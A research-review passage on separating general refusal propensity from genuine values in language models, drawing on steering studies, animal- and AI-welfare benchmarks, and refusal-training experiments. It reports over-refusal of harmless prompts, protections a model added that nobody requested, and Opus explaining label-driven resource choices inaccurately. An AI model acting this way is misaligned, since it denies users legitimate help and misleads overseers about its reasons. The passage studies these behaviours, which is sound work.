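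Distinct directions can work as one control if each partly aligns with the same underlying direction. Suppose a single direction, s, determines whether the model refuses, and the direction for some category has a cosine of 0.5 with s. Pushing the activation 10 units along the category's direction moves it 5 units along s, so a push of 20 units has the same effect on refusal as a push of 10 units along s itself. Any direction with a positive cosine with s can therefore produce refusals if the push is strong enough. The part of the push perpendicular to s may change other things about the reply.

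The directions also differ in the style of refusal they produce. Joad and colleagues had a language model classify 25 steered replies for each direction. In Gemma, the direction for unsupported requests always produced replies about the model's inability to act, even when the request was harmful, while the direction for inappropriate topics always produced replies about safety or ethics. The pattern was weaker in Llama, where the most common style for the unsupported direction, at 40% of replies, was a claim not to understand. Steering can therefore add or remove an ethical explanation while the model still refuses, which is another reason to treat such explanations as weak evidence that the model holds a value.

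Sparse autoencoders also pointed to shared and category-specific components. For each of the 11 sets in Gemma, the researchers listed the 1,000 features that most clearly separated refused harmful prompts from answered ordinary ones. They report that 878 to 893 features, depending on the layer, were on all 11 lists. This can't be right, because they also report that some pairs of lists share only 731 to 787 features. The overlap is still large, but probably partly because every set was compared with the same pool of ordinary prompts, so a feature rarely active on those prompts could make many lists.

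Features outside the shared core were specific to a few categories, such as requests for harassing messages or for translations of audio. However, a feature's label can depend on which prompts the researchers examined. They labeled one feature "Malware and doxxing requests" when they looked at crime prompts, and "Translate/Transcribe Attached Media" when they looked at unsupported requests. A feature labeled "cruelty to animals" might likewise get a different label if researchers looked at other prompts.

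### Matched prompts for two kinds of refusal

Son and colleagues avoided much of the problem with topics by using 213 of their matched sets, each containing a knowledge refusal, a safety refusal and a control for each. They computed a knowledge direction and a safety direction by subtracting each refused prompt's own control, so the directions couldn't look similar just because they shared a pool of ordinary prompts.

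The comparison covered Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, each in its original form and after additional training in the two kinds of refusal. At the layer where the two directions were most similar, their cosine similarity was between 0.70 and 0.79 in all six versions. Shared templates don't seem to explain this similarity, because the activations for the two refused prompts were less alike at every layer than those for the two controls, which used the same templates.

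The paper also reports that each direction has a projection of 0.92 to 0.95 onto the direction halfway between them, and concludes that the shared part dominates. But the projection gives no information beyond the cosine between the two directions, because it always equals √((1 + cos) / 2). Even two perpendicular directions would each have a projection of 0.71.

In a more informative test, Son and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell safety refusals from controls, then applied it to the knowledge prompts. It was right 80% to 86% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A classifier trained on knowledge refusals was right only 58% to 63% of the time on the safety prompts. They infer that safety refusals rely more on the shared component. Alternatively, the knowledge classifier may have learned to spot invented names, which would not help with requests about real people.

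Signals specific to one kind of refusal became distinct mainly in the last layers. There, the shared direction favoured words such as "sorry", while the difference between the two directions separated words about availability from words such as "illegal" and "privacy". The paper calls this pattern "commit-then-specify", meaning that the model first commits to refusing and then specifies the grounds. If so, the stated grounds may come too late to explain the commitment. But all these activations come from the last token of the prompt, so the relevant reasons could already be present at earlier tokens.

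The prompts are also unusually clear cases. The researchers started with 269 sets and kept only the 213 on which all six models refused and answered as intended. They acknowledge that this selection may underrepresent borderline requests, and the farmer's plan to crowd chickens is one.

### Changing the words of a refusal

In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, Khindkar and Povarova (2026) looked more closely at style by comparing two kinds of prompt that Gemma-2-9B refuses, harmful requests and questions about its hidden instructions. Classifiers that separated each kind from neutral questions gave two directions with a cosine similarity of 0.25.

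They then steered the model on ten questions about its instructions, using the difference between its average activations on harmful and neutral prompts. Words and phrases from a list on harm and safety rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens, while random directions of the same size gave 1.13 to 2.16. The model still refused more than 80% of the time, but its refusals mentioned harm instead of confidentiality. The reverse experiment had a much smaller effect. Steering with the direction for questions about the model raised phrases like "as a language model" from 0.21 to 2.75 per 100 tokens in refusals of harmful requests.

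The comparison with random directions makes it unlikely that just any disturbance of the network would have had the same effect. But the researchers used only ten prompts per category to find each direction, and they note that with so few points in 3,584 dimensions, some boundary will always separate the groups perfectly. Their list of safety words also includes "I cannot provide", so part of the increase reflects more formulaic refusals rather than more talk of harm. They repeated the main experiment on a smaller Gemma model and found a similar but weaker result. They haven't tested other model families.

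A direction that changes "this is confidential" to "this would be harmful" clearly carries information about wording, but it could do so even in a model that gives no weight to harm.

### Harmfulness and refusal as separate representations

If a model weighs harm, the best place to look for evidence of this may be before it decides whether to refuse. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared the last token of the user's request with the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the markers that end the user's turn. They used versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.

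The models' mistakes, answering harmful prompts and refusing harmless ones, help distinguish harmfulness from refusal. At the end of the request, harmful prompts that a model answered had activations close to those of other harmful prompts. At the end of the whole prompt, their activations were closer to those of harmless prompts that the model answered. Harmless prompts that the model refused showed the opposite change. Activations at the first position thus seem to reflect whether a request is harmful, and those at the second whether the model will refuse it. Zhao and colleagues found that the directions for harmfulness and refusal in Llama 2 had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1.

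This fits signal detection theory, which separates evidence from threshold. It also suggests how a model could refuse a prompt it would classify as safe, as Gemini 1.5 Pro seemed to do on OR-Bench.

Steering along either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction can make a model refuse a harmless request, so the researchers needed a test that tells the two apart. They added a question to each request asking whether the request could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". When they steered a harmless request along the harmfulness direction, the answer changed from "No" to "Certainly". When they steered along the refusal direction, it generally stayed at "No". This is good evidence that the directions do different things, but weaker evidence that the refusal direction leaves the model's judgement of harm unchanged, because steering along it makes negative replies more likely,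 which could be enough to keep the answer at "No".

Reblitz-Richardson (2026) later tried to extend this test in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, with mixed results. Steering along a harm direction reversed 33% of judgements in Qwen2.5-14B, but none in Llama-3.1-8B once the experiment included random directions of the same size as a control.

Zhao and colleagues report that harmfulness directions varied more between categories of risk than refusal directions did. Models may therefore represent different kinds of harm differently but still refuse them through a common final step.

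### Refusal and moral judgement

Reblitz-Richardson also compared the refusal direction with a moral judgement direction, which is the average difference between activations just before a model approves of something and just before it disapproves. At the token where the model is about to reply, the cosine similarity between the two directions was 0.10 in OLMo-3-7B, 0.08 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.32 in Qwen2.5-7B.

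The low cosines are weak evidence that refusal has little to do with morality in these models. At that token, activations vary mostly along 9 to 15 dimensions rather than thousands, so random directions often have fairly large cosines. The 95th percentiles for comparable random directions were 0.41, 0.51 and 0.42. Small cosines also often occur by chance in so few dimensions. By a rough calculation, about three in ten random pairs would be as close to perpendicular as the two directions in OLMo-3, and about one in five as close as those in Llama. The paper calls the geometry alone "under-determined", but it also interprets the low cosines as active separation, which these figures don't support.

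Reblitz-Richardson tested more directly whether moral information changes the refusal signal. The experiment used pairs of similar requests, one harmful and one harmless. While the model processed one request, Reblitz-Richardson replaced part of its activation with the corresponding part from the other, then measured how much the refusal and judgement signals changed. Restricting the swap to directions that distinguish moral stories from neutral ones shows how much of the full effect passes through moral content. For comparison, another swap used a single direction for harm.

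| Model | Cosine, refusal and judgement | Refusal effect through moral directions | Judgement effect through moral directions | Refusal effect through harm alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.10 | 24% | 66% | 33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.08 | 85% | 79% | 59% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.32 | 54% | 66% | 38% |

In OLMo-3, refusal seems to depend on harm and hardly at all on wider moral content. In Llama, refusal depends on moral content about as much as judgement does, yet Llama has the smallest cosine of the three. This can happen because a network can take in information along one direction and write its decision along a perpendicular one. The angle between two outputs therefore doesn't show whether they depend on the same considerations.

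The main result comes from 42 pairs of requests on OLMo-3. Even for this model, a related estimate of the gap between judgement and refusal has a 95% confidence interval of −0.07 to 0.39, which includes zero. OLMo-3 also refused only about 17% of the most severe requests in a graded test, so the swaps measured an internal signal more than actual refusals. Reblitz-Richardson describes the Qwen result as indeterminate and treats the other models as a check on consistency, since they differ in size, training and family at the same time.

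### From geometry to values

Suppose model T uses the same refusal direction for animals, privacy and fraud, while model U has a separate direction for animals. T could still be the better candidate for a commitment to animal welfare. U's separate direction could come from the word "slaughter", which is common in prompts about farming and rare in prompts about fraud. T might represent harm to animals separately at an earlier token and pass the result to a refusal step shared by all domains. If a farmer asked for 25 birds per square metre instead of 20, T's representation of harm could increase and make a refusal more likely, while U's reply stayed the same.

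The number of refusal directions in a model doesn't show whether it refuses for domain-specific reasons. Such reasons could operate upstream of a single shared direction, and a model could have several separate directions without having any such reasons.

Researchers would learn more from matched prompts about crowding and thinning a flock of chickens, with activations taken at the end of each request. They could compute a direction for harm to the birds, then check whether it responds to higher densities and to crowded fish described in quite different words. If it responded equally to fraud, it would represent harm in general, and if it responded to a request for a chicken recipe, it would probably represent the topic of chickens.

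Even a direction that passed these tests would show only that the model represents the harm. The severity s and the weight w of the log-odds model can vary independently inside the network. Zhao and colleagues found that retraining models to accept harmful instructions did little to change how they represented the harmfulness of those instructions. Such a model could represent the injury that crowding causes the birds and still write the farmer's plan.

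To measure how much weight a model gives to a harm, researchers have to change its representation of that harm and observe how its behaviour changes. They could steer a model along the direction for harm to birds while it answers a neutral question about barn design, using random directions and a direction for harm to people as controls. A model that gives weight to the birds should recommend more space or better ventilation. If it only refuses to discuss barns, the steering has moved the refusal threshold, and the experiment has again measured general refusal propensity.

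## Values that show without a refusal: the cases of animal and AI welfare

General refusal propensity can't raise a model's score on a test that offers no way to refuse. For example, if a model has to choose between two ventilation schedules for a chicken barn, a tendency to refuse doesn't make it more likely to choose the one that is better for the birds.

Other tests allow refusals but penalize them, usually by giving a low score to a model that declines to answer. General refusal propensity usually raises a model's score, but in these tests it lowers the score, so a model can't get a high score by refusing.

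Researchers have used both designs to study models' concern for animals and, more recently, for AI systems. People disagree about whether AI systems have welfare, but researchers don't have to settle that question to measure whether models treat one another as if they do.

### Choosing between two prepared answers

Brazilek and Dunn (2026), in *Assert, don't describe*, made refusal impossible by having the model write nothing. They prepared 50 questions about animals, each with two possible answers. One answer reaches a pro-animal conclusion. The other acknowledges the concern for animals but reaches a different conclusion, for instance by accepting a trade-off or deferring to common practice. The questions cover ten areas, including factory farming, fishing, laboratory research and pets. For each question, the researchers calculate how probable the model finds each answer, given the question:

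preference = (1/n) Σ log p(pro-animal tokens) − (1/m) Σ log p(rival tokens)

Here n and m are the numbers of tokens in the two answers. A positive value means the model assigns the pro-animal answer a higher probability per token.

The two answers use nearly the same vocabulary. On average, they share about seven terms related to animal welfare, and their overlap in such terms is 0.94, where 1 means identical sets. Brazilek and Dunn had seen why this matters in an earlier experiment, which measured how well models predicted text about animal welfare after training on different kinds of writing. Two apparent effects nearly vanished once the training passages shared the relevant words, because the models had learned vocabulary rather than a stance.

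Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B, both base models that haven't been through post-training, each preferred the pro-animal answer on 48 of the 50 questions. The average preference was 0.774 for Llama and 0.594 for Mistral. This means that, on average, each token of the pro-animal answers was about 2.2 times as probable as each token of the rival answers for Llama, and about 1.8 times as probable for Mistral.

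These scores are so close to the maximum that the number of wins can't distinguish the models. The pro-animal answers also tend to be plain statements, while the rival answers more often concede a point first, so a model that finds plain statements more probable would do well. Researchers could test for this by adding answers that concede the cost to farmers and then side with the birds.

### Open questions about animals

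Brazilek and Dunn adapted their questions from ANIMA (Animal Norms In Moral Assessment), a benchmark called the Animal Harm Benchmark until May 2026. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) describes the original set of 26 questions, which has since grown to 115. In ANIMA itself, models write their own answers, and another language model judges each answer on up to 13 dimensions, such as whether it considers the animals' interests, offers less harmful alternatives and admits uncertainty.

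Sentient Futures' *AnimalHarmBench 2.0* reports that models could score well on the earlier AnimalHarmBench by refusing to engage. ANIMA penalizes refusals, but it also penalizes short answers, so a low score may only mean that a model's answers are short.

Inspect Evals' *ANIMA* page, which documents the software for running the test, gives these scores for four small models from 2025, based on an earlier revision of the questions:

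| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Grok 4 Fast | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| Considers the animals' interests | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| Mentions harm to animals unprompted | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| Control questions | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

The control questions are about things that nobody has good reason to think sentient. All four models did almost perfectly on these, so they don't express moral concern for everything they are asked about.

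The developers later ranked larger models too. Faunalytics' *CompassionBench*, an article from before the change of name, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 came first, whereas Opus 4.5 had come last. The developers think Opus 4.6 improved because Anthropic added an instruction about harm to animals to the document that guides Claude's training. If so, the improvement might reflect a narrow trained rule, and they doubt that such instructions teach a model why animals matter.

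The scores are hard to interpret in absolute terms. *An empirical review of the Animal Harm Benchmark ANIMA* tested Qwen3-32B with different system prompts, including one that made it an "orthodox Cartesian dualist", who would regard animals as mindless machines. The benchmark ranked the versions in the expected order, but all scores fell between roughly 0.56 and 0.84. Unmodified Qwen scored 0.79, although it often recommended leather or horse racing without mentioning the animals. If the same range applies to other models, the gap between Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 mini is about half of it.

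Some of the criteria also assume contested moral views. One question asks whether to save a farmed pig or a wild boar. Claude Haiku chose the boar because of its role in the ecosystem, and the judge failed the answer for prejudice. A model could give great weight to animals and still lose points for disagreeing with the benchmark's designers about which animals to save.

#### A companion test without animals

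ANIMA's developers also released *MORU* (Moral Reasoning under Uncertainty), a benchmark about humans, aliens and digital minds. Scores range from 67.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 84.4% for GPT-5.2. According to the Faunalytics article, models rank in much the same order on MORU as on ANIMA, and the developers interpret this as evidence that compassion is a general value rather than one specific to animals.

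The similar rankings could also come from the scoring. The two benchmarks share several scoring dimensions, such as whether the advice is practical, and a model that writes long, careful answers might do well on both whatever the topic. Under either explanation, a high ANIMA score is poor evidence of a commitment specific to animals. An ANIMA score well above what the model's MORU score predicts would be better evidence, just as refusals about animals are more informative once general refusal propensity is subtracted.

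A good answer to one question also doesn't show that a model would keep its position when challenged. Lu, Luong and Chen (2026) therefore follow up in *MANTA* with economic, social and authority-based arguments against the model's position. They warn that models which respond well at first may give in.

### Booking a holiday

Giving a model an ordinary task makes it less obvious that anyone is testing its values. *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as travel agents with tools to search for and buy tickets. In one scenario, a user wants an authentic cultural spectacle in Seville and doesn't mention animals. The seven options include a bullfight, a tour of a farm that breeds fighting bulls, and a flamenco show. The study used 13 such scenarios and varied the prices, ratings and order of the options.

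A model that booked at random would avoid harmful options 65% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 avoided them 64.7% of the time, and the other nine models avoided them less often, with GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 lowest at 19%. But the researchers designed the harmful option to be the closest match to the request, so a model that only matched requests to descriptions would score far below 65% even if it had no disregard for animals.

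As a matched control, the researchers could add requests whose closest match is harmless, such as the flamenco show. If GPT-5.5 booked the closest match in 95% of those cases, its rate of about 81% for harmful options would suggest that it gives animals some weight, with a difference of 1.49 in log-odds. If it booked the harmless match only 81% of the time, there would be no evidence that harm to animals affected its choice.

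General refusal propensity can also affect the results of this test, because the scoring counts a refusal to buy anything as a good outcome. Models completed between 87% and 100% of the bookings, so failures to buy could account for up to 13 points of some models' scores.

The results varied widely between similar activities. Across models, the agents avoided the harmful option 83% of the time when it was a dolphin swim in Hawaii, but only 1% of the time when it was a marine park in Orlando. The figure was 45% for elephant rides in Thailand and 2% for camel rides in Morocco. The models tended to avoid the harmful option more often when the activity's effects on animals get more public attention (a rank correlation of 0.58 across the 13 scenarios). This looks more like learned associations with particular activities than a broad commitment, which should apply to camels as well as elephants.

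When Brazilek and colleagues changed the system prompt so that the agent worked for an ethical travel company, the share of bookings that avoided harm rose by 17 to 77 percentage points. They acknowledge that the increase may partly reflect a general ability to follow instructions.

### How models treat other models

*Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) examines whether models show consideration for one another. It defines welfare regard as a tendency to take another's possible welfare into account for its own sake, not because the other is useful to someone. The study tested five models (Kimi K3, Grok 4.3, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8) in seven settings, with the models in different roles.

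In one setting, two AI agents share a computer cluster. The tested model has six jobs and just enough time to finish them before a deadline. The other agent has six much shorter jobs and will finish none unless the tested model gives up a place in the queue. The score is the share of its jobs that the tested model sacrifices, which can be calculated from the cluster's records without a judge. A readiness to refuse would lower this score, because the other agent usually asks for space and a model prone to refusing would turn it down. Grok gave up 33.9% of its jobs, GPT-5.5 23.0%, Opus 18.7%, Kimi 17.5% and Gemini 16.4%.

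The highest-scoring model changed from one setting to another:

| Role of the tested model | Behaviour counted | Most common in |
|---|---|---|
| Manager of an agent that receives abusive comments | comforting the agent | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Researcher asked to build a distressing experiment | expressing concern for the subject | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Coworker on a shared cluster | giving up its own jobs | Grok 4.3 |
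| Peer of an agent struggling with a proof | comfort or praise | Kimi K3 |
| Peer of an agent struggling with a proof | offering practical help | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Monitor of conversations between agents | intervening for a distressed agent | Grok 4.3 |

Opus showed regard for welfare most often, averaging 38%, compared with 27% to 32% for the other models. The study comes from Anthropic and its fellows programme, and Claude models judged the written results in the researcher setting without being told which model had produced them.

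Campbell and Fiske hold that different measures of one trait should agree, so the changing rankings make it hard to treat welfare regard as a single trait. Grok almost never comforted another agent but gave up the most for one. Claude offered comfort more readily than resources, and GPT-5.5 did the reverse. Some of these differences may reflect conversational style.

#### Protections that nobody asked for

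The researcher setting counts refusals as a form of protection, so its overall scores partly reflect readiness to refuse. Souly and colleagues also relied on refusals when they gave models AI research tasks. But one of the experiments separates protection from refusal. Cassel and colleagues asked each model to build a test in which another model would work on a coding problem rigged to fail, while a judge scored its replies for signs of distress. Opus never refused the request or removed its harmful core, but when the user gave no reason for the research, 51% of its programs protected the tested model in some way. A program might give the tested model a tool for ending the session, stop when it seemed too distressed, or explain afterwards that the failure was not its fault.

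Grok added protections about as often, in 51% to 55% of its programs. It almost never expressed concern for the subject, and its rate hardly changed with the reason for the research. The protection was nearly always a way for the subject to stop, which a programmer might include just to avoid wasting computing time. A similar rate of protection therefore doesn't imply a similar concern for welfare.

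### Graded tests of stakes and cost

If a model gives weight to another's welfare, its behaviour should change with how much welfare is at stake and how much must be given up to help. Cassel and colleagues tested this with Opus 4.8 in three ways.

The researchers first asked Opus to build experiments on 66 open-weight models, from 270 million to 2.8 trillion parameters. The requests differed only in the name of the model being studied, which often includes its size. Opus expressed more concern for larger models (a rank correlation of 0.86) and protected them more (0.81). Adding scores on a standard knowledge test, used to measure capability, didn't improve the prediction from size. In one case, Opus reasoned that "lying to a 0.5B parameter model isn't a meaningful ethical issue".

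In the second test, Opus had to choose between continuing its own task and abandoning it to help a peer. The researchers wrote five versions of the peer's message, each more distressed than the last. Opus stayed on its task when the peer showed no distress or moderate distress, but almost always helped when the distress was high or extreme.

In the third test, Opus monitored a conversation in which one agent was harsh to another, and the researchers told it how many other conversations would go unreviewed if it intervened. In three of the six conversations they used, Opus always intervened when that number was below three, and did so less often as the number rose towards 200. In the other three, the number made no difference.

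A constant readiness to object, comfort or intervene can't produce these patterns, because it would be the same at every level. But each pattern has other possible explanations. The most distressed peer has also been stuck for hours, so Opus might be responding to how much help the peer needs rather than to how bad it feels. A monitor that intervened only to keep workplace language professional would also stop intervening if the cost were high enough. In another setting, Opus complained about hostile comments partly because such language "does not belong in code review".

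### Labels and framing

Some changes that shouldn't matter to welfare had large effects. In a setting where agents could share resources, Opus gave them to GPT-5.5 in 51% of cases when the researchers labelled it as Opus 4.8, but to another Opus 4.8 in only 15% of cases when they labelled it as GPT-5.5. Only the label, not the underlying model, had a clear effect, and Opus rarely mentioned this in its explanations. It usually said it was maximizing efficiency when it helped an agent with a Claude label, and focusing on its own task when it kept resources from others.

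A model can prefer its own kind and still care about welfare, as people can, and it might have reasons to trust a copy of itself. Still, the result complicates the size test, which also changed only the subject's name. GPT-5.5, whose name gives no size, received about as much expressed concern as a model with 80 billion parameters, but as much protection as one with 2 trillion.

The description of Opus's role mattered even more. Opus almost always gave up some capacity when the system prompt made it responsible for sharing capacity between agents, and almost never did when the prompt made it responsible for its own service. In the rigged coding experiment, Opus expressed concern for the subject 38% of the time when no motive was given for the user, 59% when one sentence said the user worked on AI safety, and 98% when it said the user worked on AI welfare. This could mean that Opus adopts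 whatever concern the user seems to have.

Cassel and colleagues say they haven't shown what causes any of this behaviour. They write that Claude may have "a generic aversion to *anything* that pattern-matches to harm", or may be following human norms of politeness. A generic aversion could explain the response to distress, since the more distressed messages contain more distressing words. It explains the effect of size less well, because the requests described the same harmful experiment for small and large subjects.

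### A bias towards "yes" or "no"

Some general tendencies remain even when a model has no option to refuse. Many tests of moral judgement require a yes or no answer, and a model may tend to give one of these answers whatever the question. This bias affects moral judgements much as a refusal threshold affects refusals.

Asking a question in two opposite forms can reveal it. Suppose a model says yes 30% of the time when asked whether it approves of the farmer's plan, and 20% of the time when asked whether it opposes it. The first result suggests that the model is mostly against the plan, and the second that it is mostly not. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separates the stance, z, from the bias, b:

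z = p₊ + p₋ − 1

b = p₊ − p₋

p₊ is the chance that the model supports the plan when "yes" means support, and p₋ is the chance when "no" means support. In the example, p₊ is 0.30 and p₋ is 0.80, so z is 0.10 and b is −0.50. The model is close to neutral but has a strong tendency to say no. It answers "yes" at rates of 0.30 and 0.20 in the two cases. The stance z is the difference between these rates, and the bias b is their sum minus 1. In signal detection theory, sensitivity similarly comes from a difference and the threshold from a sum.

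Huang applied this method to 20 moral dilemmas and ten models, some with several reasoning settings, in 1.35 million trials. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had the largest apparent bias, at −0.91. A model with that bias and no stance would answer "no" about 95% of the time to both forms of the question. Someone who asked such a model only whether it approved of harming an animal would probably conclude that it had a firm moral commitment.

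Huang then varied the order in which "yes" and "no" appeared in the prompt. For Sonnet 4.5, −0.70 of the bias came from the word itself and −0.21 from its position. Replacing the words with the letters A and B revealed a separate bias toward affirming whatever the question proposes. GPT-5.6-Luna, with its reasoning effort set to none, had an apparent yes-no bias of only −0.08 but a preference for affirming of 0.42. When Huang formed the opposite question by rewriting the whole question instead of swapping "approve" for "oppose", the preference for affirming fell to between 0.07 and 0.13 and was no longer clearly different from zero.

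These biases are largest when a model is nearly undecided and disappear when it has a firm view, because it then answers both forms consistently. They are therefore most likely to mislead researchers about contested cases like the farmer's.

Huang also had the models rate each course of action on numerical scales and, in a separate test, state a decision in their own words, which another model then classified. The two methods ranked the dilemmas similarly within each model, with a median correlation of 0.87. Researchers can therefore measure a moral stance without relying on refusals or yes-no answers.

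### The veterinary dilemmas

Two of the 20 dilemmas concern a vet, and Huang had to analyse them separately because some models refused to answer. About 4.3% of all trials were marked as refusals, and the great majority involved these two dilemmas. General refusal propensity can't explain this concentration, since the same models answered the other 18, which include dilemmas about war and assisted suicide.

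Claude Sonnet 4.6's refusals to rate the two dilemmas varied with its reasoning setting, which suggests that they did not come from a value concerning animals or veterinary care. The model refused none of 480 requests when Huang gave it a budget of 8,000 tokens for reasoning. With reasoning switched off or set to low effort, it refused between 471 and 479 of the 480. Huang collected the three sets of answers over the same period.

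The model probably hadn't reasoned its way to a different moral view, since it used a median of seven tokens of its 8,000-token budget across the study. Sonnet 4.6 had also started refusing these dilemmas between two rounds of data collection. Huang describes the refusals as specific to the provider, which leaves open whether the model or a filter around it produced them.

A researcher who tested only one of the settings that refused would have found an almost perfect domain-specific effect. The effect would have passed a comparison with unrelated domains, but it lacked the stability that a commitment requires. Before interpreting such a refusal as a value, researchers should at least repeat the test with different reasoning settings and on different dates.

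### What a graded response proves

A graded response is harder to produce by accident. Suppose a model runs the ventilation in the farmer's barn and can choose a stronger setting that costs x euros more per week. If p is the probability that it chooses the stronger setting, a simple model is

log[p / (1 − p)] = b + w · s − k · x

where s is the harm to the birds without the extra ventilation, w is the weight the model gives to that harm, and k is its sensitivity to cost. Any constant leaning, such as a preference for the first option, goes into b. The model is equally likely to choose either setting when

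x = (b + w · s) / k

Researchers can find this switching point by raising the cost until the model changes its choice. Suppose the model switches at €40 when there are 15 birds per square metre and at €90 when there are 20. The leaning b affects both figures equally, so it can't explain the €50 difference. If nothing else in the prompts changed, the density must have affected the model's choice.

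This doesn't prove that the model gives weight to the birds' welfare. Its response might instead reflect a prediction that more birds would die at the higher density, reducing the farmer's income. To test that, researchers could state that the farmer's insurance covers any losses, or vary something that affects the birds' comfort but not their survival. They could also test whether the model reacts to alarming words by asking it to run a "torture test" on a ventilation fan.

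Even if the welfare of the birds explains the €50, the model may respond just as strongly to every kind of harm. This is where a control in an unrelated domain helps. The same model could choose whether to pay for better protection of customers' private data, with either a few records at risk or many. Researchers would then compare how far the switching point moves in each domain:

| | Change for animals | Change for privacy | Ratio |
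|---|---|---|---|
| Model V | €50 | €50 | 1 |
| Model W | €50 | €10 | 5 |

Dividing one change by the other cancels k, the model's sensitivity to cost. The ratio still depends on the densities and numbers of records used, but these were the same for both models, so W gives animals five times as much weight relative to privacy as V does.

The same control would strengthen the results for Opus 4.8. Researchers could vary the number of people affected by a data leak and see whether Opus abandons its own task as readily as it does for a distressed peer. They should also run both scenarios under each description of Opus's role. Otherwise, an effect of the role description could be mistaken for a difference between the domains.

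## Training a refusal or a value in one domain and measuring its spread

Comparing finished models can show that refusals about animals and refusals about fraud are correlated, but not that one affects the other. To test for an effect, researchers can train a model in one domain and measure what else changes.

### What each explanation predicts

Suppose researchers take a model that would write the chicken farmer's plan and train it on replies that reject requests to crowd or injure farm animals. They then compare it with an untrained copy. The training may have raised the model's general refusal propensity, taught it a narrow rule or given it a broader commitment to animals, and each predicts a different pattern:

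| Test after training | General propensity | Narrow rule | Commitment to animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests like the training examples | more refusals | more refusals | more refusals |
| Harmful requests about fish or pets | more refusals | little change | more refusals |
| Harmless requests about farm animals | more refusals | little change | little change |
| Harmful requests about fraud | more refusals | little change | little change |
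| Harmless requests about fraud | more refusals | little change | little change |
| Ventilation choices, with no option to refuse | no change | no change | more weight to the birds |

Testing only requests similar to the training examples would give the same result in all three cases. The patterns can also mix. For example, a rule triggered by the topic of farming would also make the model refuse harmless farming questions more often.

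The untrained copy isn't a sufficient control, because almost any training can change refusals. Hunter and colleagues trained copies of three models on examples that targeted no particular trait. This made Qwen3.5-9B slightly more compliant with harmful requests, by 0.15 standard deviations. Training it on other traits had a larger effect, 0.56 on average. Across all 24 traits, these average shifts closely tracked the differences between the model and its base version (a correlation of 0.88), so further training may partly undo post-training. A second copy trained on neutral examples would reveal this drift, which could otherwise hide some of the spread of a trained refusal.

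In the same study, training one trait typically affected other traits about a quarter as much as the trained one. Training on cooperation had the unwelcome effect of making all three models more compliant with harmful requests.

To compare experiments of different strength, Chen and Shen (2026), in *Value Alignment Tax*, divide the change in another value by the size of the change in the target:

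spread = (average change in the other value) / |average change in the target value|

If training on farm animals raised the log-odds of refusal by 2 in that domain and by 0.5 for fraud, the spread would be 0.5/2 = 0.25. This ratio is unreliable when training barely changes refusals in the trained domain, and some of the gains that Chen and Shen report are as small as 0.02.

Spread can be small when researchers only measure survey answers. *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift* (2025) trained three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to rate one value lower. The target value's rating fell by 2.3 to 2.6 points, while ratings of other values moved by 0.2 to 0.6 points, or about 0.07 to 0.23 times as much. Training might spread less between a model's ratings than between its behaviours.

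### Training on political refusals

In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to refuse political manipulation and targeted persuasion but still answer factual questions about politics. They used about 40,000 AI-written political requests, each paired with a refusal. Qwen3-8B itself generated most of the refusals when instructed to refuse. A single attempt failed to produce a usable refusal for 19.9% of the requests, and repeated attempts with stronger instructions reduced this to 0.2%. Dropping the failed requests instead could have removed the hardest cases from the training data.

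After four passes through the data, refusals of harmful political requests had risen from 9.5% to 84.8%, and unsafe replies on three general safety benchmarks had fallen from 26.3% to 0.1% of prompts. Refusals of XSTest's harmless prompts had also risen, from 2% to 74%. If training moved only the refusal threshold, z would rise equally for every kind of prompt. It rose by 2.3 for the harmful political requests and by 2.7 for the harmless XSTest prompts, so the training seems mainly to have raised general refusal propensity rather than spread a concern about harm from politics to other domains.

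López-Ávila and colleagues then added harmless requests with answers. These are averages over two training runs, after 12 passes:

| Training data | Harmful political requests refused | Harmless political requests refused | Harmless XSTest prompts refused | Unsafe replies, general benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5% | not reported | 2.0% | 26.3% |
| Political refusals only | 83.6% | 63.6% | 70.0% | 0.2% |
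| Refusals, plus the model's own answers to general prompts | 76.0% | 31.0% | 3.0% | 20.6% |
| Refusals, plus another source's answers to general prompts and answers to harmless political requests | 74.8% | 1.8% | 9.0% | 19.0% |

With either set of answers, the model still refused about three-quarters of the harmful political requests but lost most of its improvement on the general safety benchmarks. That improvement therefore depended largely on a readiness to refuse everything. The added examples may also have reduced it in another way. The training penalized any departure from the original model's predictions on harmless prompts, which could have kept the model close to its original behaviour on other prompts too.

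The harmless political requests come from matched pairs. In one pair, the harmless version asks what role the Australian Border Force played in a refugee policy, and the harmful version asks the model to argue that the Force's enforcement of the policy was malicious. On 1,539 held-out pairs, a model trained on refusals alone refused 91.9% of the harmful versions and 32.9% of the harmless ones. Adding about 5,000 harmless requests to the training data lowered these rates to 87.7% and 4.2%. Sensitivity (d′) rose from 1.84 to 2.89 and the threshold for refusing (c) from −0.48 to 0.29, so the model became both better at separating the two kinds of request and less ready to refuse.

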